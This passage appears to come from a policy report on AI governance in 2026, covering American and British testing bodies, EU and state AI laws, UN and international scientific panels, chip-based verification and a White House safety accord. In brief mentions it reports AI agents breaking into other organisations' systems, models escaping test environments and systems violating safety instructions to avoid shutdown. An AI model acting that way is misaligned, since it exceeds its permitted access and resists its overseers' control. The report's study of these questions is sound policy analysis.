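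Officials finished the detailed framework in early August and planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still secret on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). For now, it also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. A company can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, so early testing would arguably be most useful for these models.

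The word "voluntary" also needs some qualification. In mid-June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

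The American government has enforcement power, but the testers do not control it. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, with little effect on the decision. The outcome depended on a struggle among the president's chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, business leaders and others. The nuclear industry's inspectors also rely on other bodies for enforcement, but the insurer and the regulator regularly use their work, an arrangement the AI testers lack.

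### Who the American testers answer to

In June 2026, officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to reverse this. In his letter, which appears in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argues that the centre's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre's web page lists an assessment, released on 16 June, of another Chinese model, so the ban either began slightly later or had exceptions.

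In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to work under the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, cites two former officials who described a request that the centre report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

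Both could happen. The centre had little influence in June, when it was further from the White House, so distance alone was not helping it much. But an informal reporting line leaves no clear record of who changed a finding, and if findings are not published, outsiders cannot compare them with the evidence.

### Britain's larger institute

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an AI safety summit it was hosting, and built it from an existing government task force. In February 2025, a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It kept its main job of testing advanced models for dangerous abilities.

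The British institute has far more money than the American centre, although estimates of the gap vary. The Associated Press figures imply a British budget of about $80 million a year, and Transformer's imply nearly $90 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the American centre's staff. A software trade association quoted in the Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Supportive* says the British institute has ten times the funding and staff, which looks too high for 2026.

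Funding seems to make a difference. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found, but none that the American centre found. The British institute still publishes its own warnings and works closely with the national cybersecurity agency. Its technology chief, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister.

The British institute has no statutory basis and cannot compel a company to do anything. Ministers created it and could close it, as is usual in Britain. It depends on the goodwill of mostly American companies, which have cooperated partly because its testers find faults the companies would like to fix. That incentive would be weakest when the institute found something that should stop a profitable release.

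### Laws with penalties

The European Union already had a bill well advanced when the alarm came, an advantage Kingdon would have predicted. The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. ChatGPT then made it obvious that one model could have thousands of uses, and during 2023 lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the bill. The Act became law in August 2024.

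In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that didn't. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines.

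| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces the strictest duties | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and revenue above $500 million | Broadly the same as in California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks and protect models from theft | Publish a safety plan and follow it; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
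| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

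None of these laws requires a government to approve a model before its release. They differ most in the size of their fines. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, while a California fine of $1 million would equal about 26 minutes of revenue. The American penalties could still matter, because a finding that a company had lied about its safety plan would help anyone suing it. But the fines alone would not stop a company determined to release a model.

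The European law has been slow to take full effect. For the first year, companies had duties but the Commission could not fine them, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that shows developers how to meet the duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal left the main duties for general-purpose models in place, but it showed that industry could still win delays after a law had passed.

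The state laws face a different threat. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, and his administration considered using federal grants to press states not to enforce them. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House plan from June 2026 that would have overridden such laws for three years. The plan stalled because most Democrats thought it overrode too much. OpenAI wants states to pass similar laws that Congress can later turn into a single national standard. Anthropic opposes overriding the state laws unless a federal law is at least as strong.

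### The four checks applied

| | Own legal basis | Secure money and staff | Lever | Survived a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American testing centre | No | No | None of its own | Yes for testing; it later lost its freedom to publish |
| British institute | No | Fairly secure | None | Yes, in 2024 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Weak: the next president can revoke it | Existing agency budgets | Officially none, with export controls in the background | Not yet tested |
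| EU AI Act | Yes | An office within the Commission | Large fines | Partly: a new Commission kept it but sought delays |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Existing state offices | Small fines | Not yet tested; Newsom leaves office in January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Small fines | Not yet in effect |

The government testing bodies that know most about AI models have the weakest legal position, and the laws with penalties mostly leave testing to the companies. The EU's AI Act comes closest to combining expertise with enforcement, because the Commission can demand access to models and evaluate them itself. The Commission gained the power to fine developers only four months ago, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use that power.

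### What 2026 added

The alarm of 2023 produced the two testing bodies and the European rules for general-purpose models, and it started the arguments that led to the state laws, but not every testing body and law that exists in 2026 came from it. By early 2025 the American response was in decline, much as Downs's theory would predict. The order was gone, though a small office was still running.

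Mythos then revived the government's interest, and over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents were much closer to Birkland's focusing events than anything in 2023, because they had identifiable victims and lawmakers reacted to one of them by name. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a pending bill to include new rules on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

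The surviving office was useful when the alarm returned because it could sign new testing agreements in May without waiting for Congress to create a new office. But the administration then gave the decisive role to the NSA. This suggests that an office that survives on a small budget may be ready for the next alarm and still not be given the main role in the response.

In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for six years (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Even if later budgets provided all of it, the six-year total would fund the British institute for only about a year and a half. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it. The bill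 would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. It would protect the centre from abolition by a hostile administration, but it would not oblige companies to submit their models.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Their committee chairs can then hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which could force the administration to explain its secret framework and the ban on publishing. The new majority will probably also make it harder to override state laws unless strong federal rules replace them. Any bill that has not passed by early January expires with the old Congress, so supporters of the centre would have to introduce theirs again. Trump could still veto it, and an override would need two thirds of both houses. The unanimous committee vote suggests that a law protecting the centre could win Republican support, but compulsory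 testing would be much harder to pass.

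## Attempts to copy earlier institutions for AI

The offices and laws that followed the alarm of 2023 were mostly national. For international arrangements, and for rules companies might set themselves, people have often looked to institutions that already worked for other technologies. Attempts to copy the climate panel, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the American nuclear industry's inspection institute have had very different results.

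### Two scientific panels

In November 2023, Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government, 30 nations agreed there to develop an independent international report on the risks and capabilities of the most advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the work and put the secretariat in its own testing institute. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

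Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with full discretion over its content and did not need any government to approve the text. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the European Union, nominated experts to an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback.

Bengio confirmed that the United States did not endorse the second edition, although its Commerce Department had backed the first and American officials had commented on drafts of the second. The refusal was a diplomatic setback but did not delay publication, whereas one determined government can delay a climate panel summary for days.

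The UN General Assembly created another panel in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 experts, no more than two of the same nationality, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel publishes one report a year. It may not study military AI, which excludes some of the uses that governments fear most.

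More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 candidates by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate, who called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two of its members are American. The members chose Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, to chair the panel, and published a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after their first meeting. A comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

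People have often compared the UN panel with the climate panel, as United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes, but the two work quite differently:

| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Experts chosen by a bureau that governments elect | About 30 writers under Bengio | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
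| Government approval | Line by line, for the summaries | None | None |
| Time between full reports | Five to seven years | About one year | One year |
| Main customer | Negotiators of the climate treaty | Governments at the AI summits | A yearly UN discussion |
| Support | A trust fund and a small secretariat | The British testing institute and a research institute in Quebec | Existing UN staff and voluntary donations |

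The AI panels had good reason to drop line-by-line approval. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three- to eightfold in a year. Over six years, a typical interval between the climate panel's reports, it would grow more than 1,200-fold even at the slower rate. The trend may not last that long, but a report on the climate panel's schedule would be too outdated to be useful. Even Bengio's yearly report needed two interim updates between its first and second editions.

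Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) questioned the UN panel's independence in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They asked whether governments filter its findings, as they do at the climate panel. The United Nations says that it neither reviews nor approves the findings, which answers the question about formal control. The paper's other criticisms are harder to dismiss. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation) but not the amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of its members' interests. It also reported a "broad consensus" without showing where members disagreed, although documenting disagreement is part of its job. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the project.

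Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel warns against relying on AI developers to assess their own systems, yet takes much of its own evidence from developers. It may have little choice, because it does no testing itself. Outsiders need the owner's permission to study an unreleased AI model, whereas climate scientists can measure the temperature without permission from an oil company.

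The most important thing missing from both copies is a body that needs their next report. The UN panel presents its work to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and others exchange views but do not negotiate rules. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms at a review during its 2027–28 session.

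This need not prevent the AI panels from succeeding, since the climate panel was more than two years old when treaty talks began. But American officials took part in the climate panel from the start, whereas the AI panels have to persuade an American government that has kept its distance from them. Both AI panels also depend heavily on Bengio, whose views are well known because he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. His reputation helps attract other scientists, but it also makes it easier for opponents to call the panels' conclusions one man's opinion.

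### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI systems, modelled on the IAEA. Academics had made similar proposals earlier. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the IAEA was a frequent model. Some go further and revive the idea of international control from the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal is closer to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Under it, the leading countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together keep chips from countries that refused to join.

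No such agency exists in December 2026. The AI summits were the obvious place to begin discussing one, but their focus shifted away from risk. At Bletchley, and at Seoul in May 2024, governments and companies broadly agreed to address the risks but avoided binding rules, as *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* recounts. At the third meeting, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios (2025). The United States and Britain then refused to sign the final declaration. It was not binding, although Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* called it a treaty in its headline. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, criticised the meeting for turning to "boosterism" just when company leaders were predicting much more powerful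 systems.

India hosted the fourth meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. In a foreword to Bengio's report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that safety was closely tied to inclusion for India and other developing countries, and he called for fair access to computing power and data.

All this was a retreat from safety for the American government, but not necessarily for governments that wanted help with AI. Developing countries joined the IAEA largely because it offered help with reactors and training. The organisers of the Geneva meeting received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and governments were the only group to rank help with building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. An inspection agency for AI would therefore probably have to offer governments other help besides inspections, and accept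 the risk that a few would misuse it.

China and the United States, the two governments that matter most, are each gathering their own partners. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, has 24 signatories. Tanner and colleagues do not mention inspection as a purpose of either.

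### Can inspectors count chips instead of uranium?

An inspector can't count intelligence, and software leaves no trace that a detector could pick up from outside a building. Most serious proposals therefore concentrate on the specialised chips that companies use to train AI models. Inspectors would need to do four things:

1. Record how many advanced chips the factories produce and who buys them.
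2. Visit the data centres to check that the chips are there.
3. Check what the chips have been doing, and in particular whether anyone has used them for a large undeclared training run.
4. Keep track of the finished model, which is a file of numbers called weights.

A rough calculation shows why the first two might work. California's AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a training run of that size would take 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 chips. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity supplier.

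Only a few countries would need to take part at first. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. A few countries also control critical parts of the chip supply chain.

The comparison with uranium becomes weaker after that:

| | Bomb material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Gives off radiation | No radiation, though large sites use a lot of power |
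| Dangerous quantity | Depends mostly on physics | Falls as training methods improve |
| Peaceful uses | A few, mainly power, medicine and research | Nearly every part of the economy |
| Copying | Each bomb needs more material | Anyone with the weights can copy the model |

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have serious trouble keeping a fixed threshold for inspection. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given AI model every year, the same model would need an eighth as many chips after three years. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspect more and more sites, or else let models it once considered dangerous be built without inspection. The copying of trained models is an even worse problem. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on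 chips, concede that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

Hatz also describes a more hopeful argument by Mauricio Baker, who studied how inspectors verified nuclear arms agreements. Baker concluded that the problems of verifying AI agreements might be no worse than those inspectors had already managed, but that governments would have to focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. The American and Soviet governments could agree to on-site inspections in 1987 partly because specialists had worked on verification for decades.

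At least for now, inspectors could detect large training runs by tracking chips, much as they track uranium to detect nuclear weapons work, but tracking chips would not control finished models. Governments could create something like the "red light" of the Acheson-Lilienthal report by requiring every large data centre to register, which would make any unregistered centre a violation. Inspectors would still not know what happened inside the registered centres, where the same chips can train a new model one week and run an existing one for customers the next.

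Even perfect inspections would not solve the political problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a rival will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have not reached a similar understanding about AI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries deter each other from seeking a decisive lead by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. This would need no international agency, but without inspectors, each government would have to rely on spies to learn how far its rivals had got.

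### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company training and deploying the most advanced models should have:

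1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it breaks into computer systems.
2. A separate internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments, so the promise about hacking addressed a kind of failure that had already happened.

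Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and do not have to publish the results. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Two of the signatories soon went further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, now had access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations decide what to publish, though OpenAI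 can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The evaluators also resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, but those inspectors work for the government, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

The nuclear industry's institute, INPO, is the better comparison for the accord as a whole, because both began as promises by competing companies to check their own conduct. But INPO grades every plant on the same scale, while under the accord six companies could hire six auditors with different methods, and nobody could rank the companies. The AI evaluators are better in one respect, because they can publish their findings, while INPO keeps its reports secret. METR also works with two rival companies, so it could share some lessons between them if its agreements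 allow it.

The nuclear companies also share insurance and liability. The AI companies have no similar arrangement, so if Meta caused a disaster, Google would owe nothing under the accord. Hatz did find some work on adapting nuclear liability law to AI disasters.

AI companies share a reputation, but this may give them less reason to cooperate than it gave the electricity companies that owned nuclear reactors. If six AI companies were equally likely to cause a disaster, five sixths of the danger to each would come from the others, compared with 97 per cent for the owner of two reactors in 1979. More importantly, most of the electricity companies had local monopolies, while an AI company can win customers when a rival gets into trouble. In June 2026, the government's export-control order disabled two of Anthropic's models worldwide for 18 days but left its competitors' models running. That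 gave each company a reason to avoid becoming the next target, but little reason to help a rival improve. However, the later restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suggest that one company's problems may still hurt the whole industry.

That order also shows that the American government can threaten AI companies. But the nuclear regulator's threat was useful to INPO because it was fairly predictable. A plant manager knew which failures could lead to a shutdown, and INPO could warn of them. An AI auditor cannot easily give a board the same kind of warning, because it is hard to predict what would provoke the White House.

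The accord is only two months old, and the companies could still create a common inspectorate at their regular meetings. But the electricity companies founded INPO just after one of them had lost a reactor, and no AI company has yet suffered a loss that would frighten its competitors as much.

### Are the analogies misleading?

Many writers think that nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. Governments owned the first atomic technology, whereas private companies lead in AI and sell it to the public. Nuclear weapons have one purpose, while the same AI model can help a student, a chemist or a criminal. Software changes faster than treaties and is easy to copy. Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, but experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

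Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the critics misunderstand the comparison's purpose. Scholars also use it to describe rivalry between countries more precisely, to learn what failed, and to make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. If an IAEA for AI would not work, finding out why would be useful. This is a good reason to study nuclear history but not to copy nuclear institutions, which many of the works she reviewed warn against. Her sample probably makes the comparison look more useful than it is, because she included only works that drew recommendations for AI from nuclear history.

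The critics can point to the European Union's AI Act, which took its approach from product-safety law. The Act already sets legal duties and allows large fines, which no AI institution modeled on a nuclear one does. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel treats existing rules like these as inadequate when it could have built on them. They have a point, although it is too early to judge how well the Act works. The nuclear comparison seems more useful for problems that product-safety law was never meant to solve, such as rivalry between two governments that each fear the other will get ahead.

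A more basic objection is that the alarm is exaggerated. Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's highest award with Bengio, has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They also argue that restricting AI as governments restrict nuclear material would concentrate it in a few hands and make society less able to cope with failures. Narayanan and Kapoor both contributed to Bengio's 2026 report, so at least one of the panels has included sceptics.

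Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel for a related reason. They say it focuses on catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems, gives much less attention to the harm and inequality that existing systems cause, and does not explain how it chose these priorities.

Evidence from 2026 has weakened the sceptics' case but not refuted it. Anthropic alone has reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and in laboratory tests AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. These are real failures of control, but far less serious than the disasters at issue in the 2023 statement on extinction. Bengio's panels do not claim to know that such disasters will happen, but describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may choose the wrong rules and one that waits for proof may act too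 late.

An exaggerated alarm can still produce a useful institution. The hazards that biologists feared in 1975 never appeared, but their safety rules did little lasting damage because the NIH could loosen them. A scientific panel on AI can similarly correct its predictions in its next yearly report. A treaty that rationed chips would be much harder to undo, so people sceptical of the alarm about AI have far more reason to oppose an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency than a scientific panel.

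## Testing the explanations of why some institutions lasted

It is easy to explain an institution's survival after the fact. Some institutions would have lasted anyway, so it helps to know first how often institutions end in a sample that wasn't chosen for success.

### How often institutions end

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, the political scientist David Lewis (2002) used the American government's manual to list 426 federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them were gone. That is 59 per cent, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, though Lewis gives 62 per cent. His data cover about 6,550 years of agency life in total, so on average about 3.8 per cent of agencies ended each year. If that rate held steady, half of all agencies would be gone after 18 years, and only one in seven would reach 50, the age of the recombinant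 DNA guidelines.

Many of these endings were less final than they sound. Lewis counted an agency as terminated when its name, location and functions had all changed, even if some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. The Atomic Energy Commission would presumably count as terminated by this definition.

Politics had a large effect on which agencies ended. Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by the executive branch. The risk rose by about 67 per cent when a different party held the presidency than at the agency's founding. A separate line in the federal budget made little difference, though Lewis used this to measure an agency's size, not the security of its funding. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) found that agencies also lasted longer if the law protected them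 from the president, for example by giving their heads fixed terms. He argues that such agencies stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish them. President Trump's dismissal of a nuclear safety commissioner in 2025 suggests that fixed terms now offer less protection than they did in Lewis's data.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that agencies were most at risk of being abolished about five years after they began work, not at the start. They argue that politicians need time to find out whether an agency is failing, and that they learn mostly from occasional scandals and accidents. The American AI testing centre is three years old, so its period of highest risk may still be ahead. It also has no statute and works under a president from a different party from its founder's.

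British ministers behave in much the same way. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied the executive agencies of government departments between 1989 and 2012. They found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them.

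Many international organisations also end. Governments founded 561 between 1815 and 2005, and 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. In another dataset, cited in *Governance abhors a vacuum* (2023), 200 of 534 organisations had ended. Still, few end in any one year. About 5 per cent of existing organisations ended during the whole of the 1980s, and 18 per cent during the 1990s.

Organisations with members all over the world survived much better than regional ones. Technical bodies did well, while alliances and other security organisations did badly. Larger organisations also seemed to survive better, although this may be because successful organisations attract more members. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in *What Kills International Organizations?*, found that external shocks, such as wars, were a leading reason organisations ended. Major organisations are much less likely to end than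 minor ones. *The Death of Major International Organizations*, by Dijkstra and Debre, identifies only 21 major organisations that have ended since 1815.

An organisation can also keep its office open and achieve very little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined 70 international organisations that promote trade, year by year from 1948 to 2013. An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded with each other at least as much as their wealth, location and history would predict. Gray called it a "zombie" if it was active but its members traded less than that. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff could act independently of the member governments and if their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to work.

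This is a crude test because trade depends on many other things, but it suggests that a list of surviving organisations greatly overstates how many are doing their job. By similar reasoning, the climate convention was a zombie for most of its first two decades, when governments met every year but emissions kept rising.

However, a dormant organisation can be worth keeping. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, gives the example of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, founded in 1948 to administer American aid under the Marshall Plan. It had much less to do once the aid ended, but its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which took on new work such as economic statistics and reviews of national policy.

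### Twelve cases and seven explanations

The table covers the main institutions that the alarms produced and some that they failed to produce. It includes the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, the climate panel's predecessor, because it is one of the few bodies that started work and then gradually stopped. It omits the Kyoto Protocol and New START because their limits were designed to be temporary.

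| Case | Visible disaster | Plan ready in advance | Narrow task | Lever | Powerful party needed it | No rival abroad gained by refusing | Compliance got cheaper | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US control of atomic energy, 1946 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, under successors |
| International atomic ownership, 1946 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, on paper | No | No | – | Never founded |
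| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear industry's institute (INPO), 1979 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | No | No | No | No | No | No | – | Never agreed |
| Nuclear winter panel, 1983 onwards | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | – | Not founded in the 1980s |
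| Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, 1986 | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Yes | – | No, last met in 1990 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Climate panel (IPCC), 1988 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Climate convention, 1992 | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes, but its aim is unmet |
| AI testing bodies, 2023 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Too early to say |

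Several of these scores are debatable. Hiroshima scores only "partly" because it was an attack rather than an accident. The ozone hole looked alarming on a map but had not visibly hurt anyone. The American atomic law gets a "yes" for a ready plan because it kept the basic design of the War Department's bill. The Soviet Union was secretly working on biological weapons, but the recombinant DNA guidelines still get a "yes" for the absence of a foreign rival because American biologists did not need Soviet consent to adopt safety rules.

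### Disasters and ready plans

The industry's institute is the best evidence that disasters create lasting institutions, since the electricity companies founded it within months of Three Mile Island. The recombinant DNA guidelines are the best counterexample, because they were adopted when nobody had been hurt. A disaster is also not sufficient, since Hiroshima came before both the American law, which passed, and the plan for international ownership, which failed.

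Whether a plan existed before the alarm explains the outcomes better. The plan for the climate panel was a year old by the hot summer of 1988. The freeze campaign and the nuclear winter scientists had no comparable proposal for a public body, and none followed. The plan for international atomic ownership counts against this explanation, because it was detailed and became official American policy but still failed. A plan also does not always have to exist beforehand. The biologists wrote their rules after raising the alarm, and their moratorium gave them time to do it.

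### Narrow tasks and levers

The evidence is mixed on whether a narrow purpose helps an institution last. The Montreal Protocol began with a short list of chemicals, which made it fairly easy to measure compliance and develop substitutes. But the climate convention covers almost the whole economy and has lasted for more than thirty years. Among international organisations more widely, the Universal Postal Union has lasted since 1874, but the Union of Banana Exporting Countries, which also had a narrow purpose, lasted only from 1974 to 1996. Organisations with very general purposes also did well.

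The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and both functions continued after the commission was abolished. Its history suggests that a broad mandate can threaten an agency's survival more than it threatens the survival of the agency's functions.

The recombinant DNA guidelines are the best evidence that institutions last when they can punish people who break their rules, since researchers who violated the guidelines could lose their grants. Tying rules to funding also worked elsewhere in American biomedical research. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how, after revelations of abuse in medical experiments, Congress passed a law in 1974 that required local boards to review federally funded research on human subjects. These boards still operate. The climate panel is a counterexample, because it has lasted 38 years without being able to punish anyone.

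The power to enforce rules probably matters more for whether people obey them than for whether an institution survives. Even the threat of regulation can help. The Center on Long-Term Risk found that researchers and companies were more likely to regulate themselves when the government looked ready to step in, as Congress did during the recombinant DNA debate.

### Who needed the institution, and who could refuse it

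The most informative comparison is between the climate panel and the advisory group that came before it. Both reviewed the same science in the same years, and neither could make anyone act on its findings, but only the panel is still running. Several American agencies wanted the panel, for conflicting reasons, while no government needed the advisory group.

The climate convention is the hardest case for this explanation, because the United States accepted it but never seemed to need it much. The failed plan for atomic ownership also shows that a powerful party may need a proposal without needing the institution it would create. Some American officials supported the plan because they could blame the Soviet Union if it failed.

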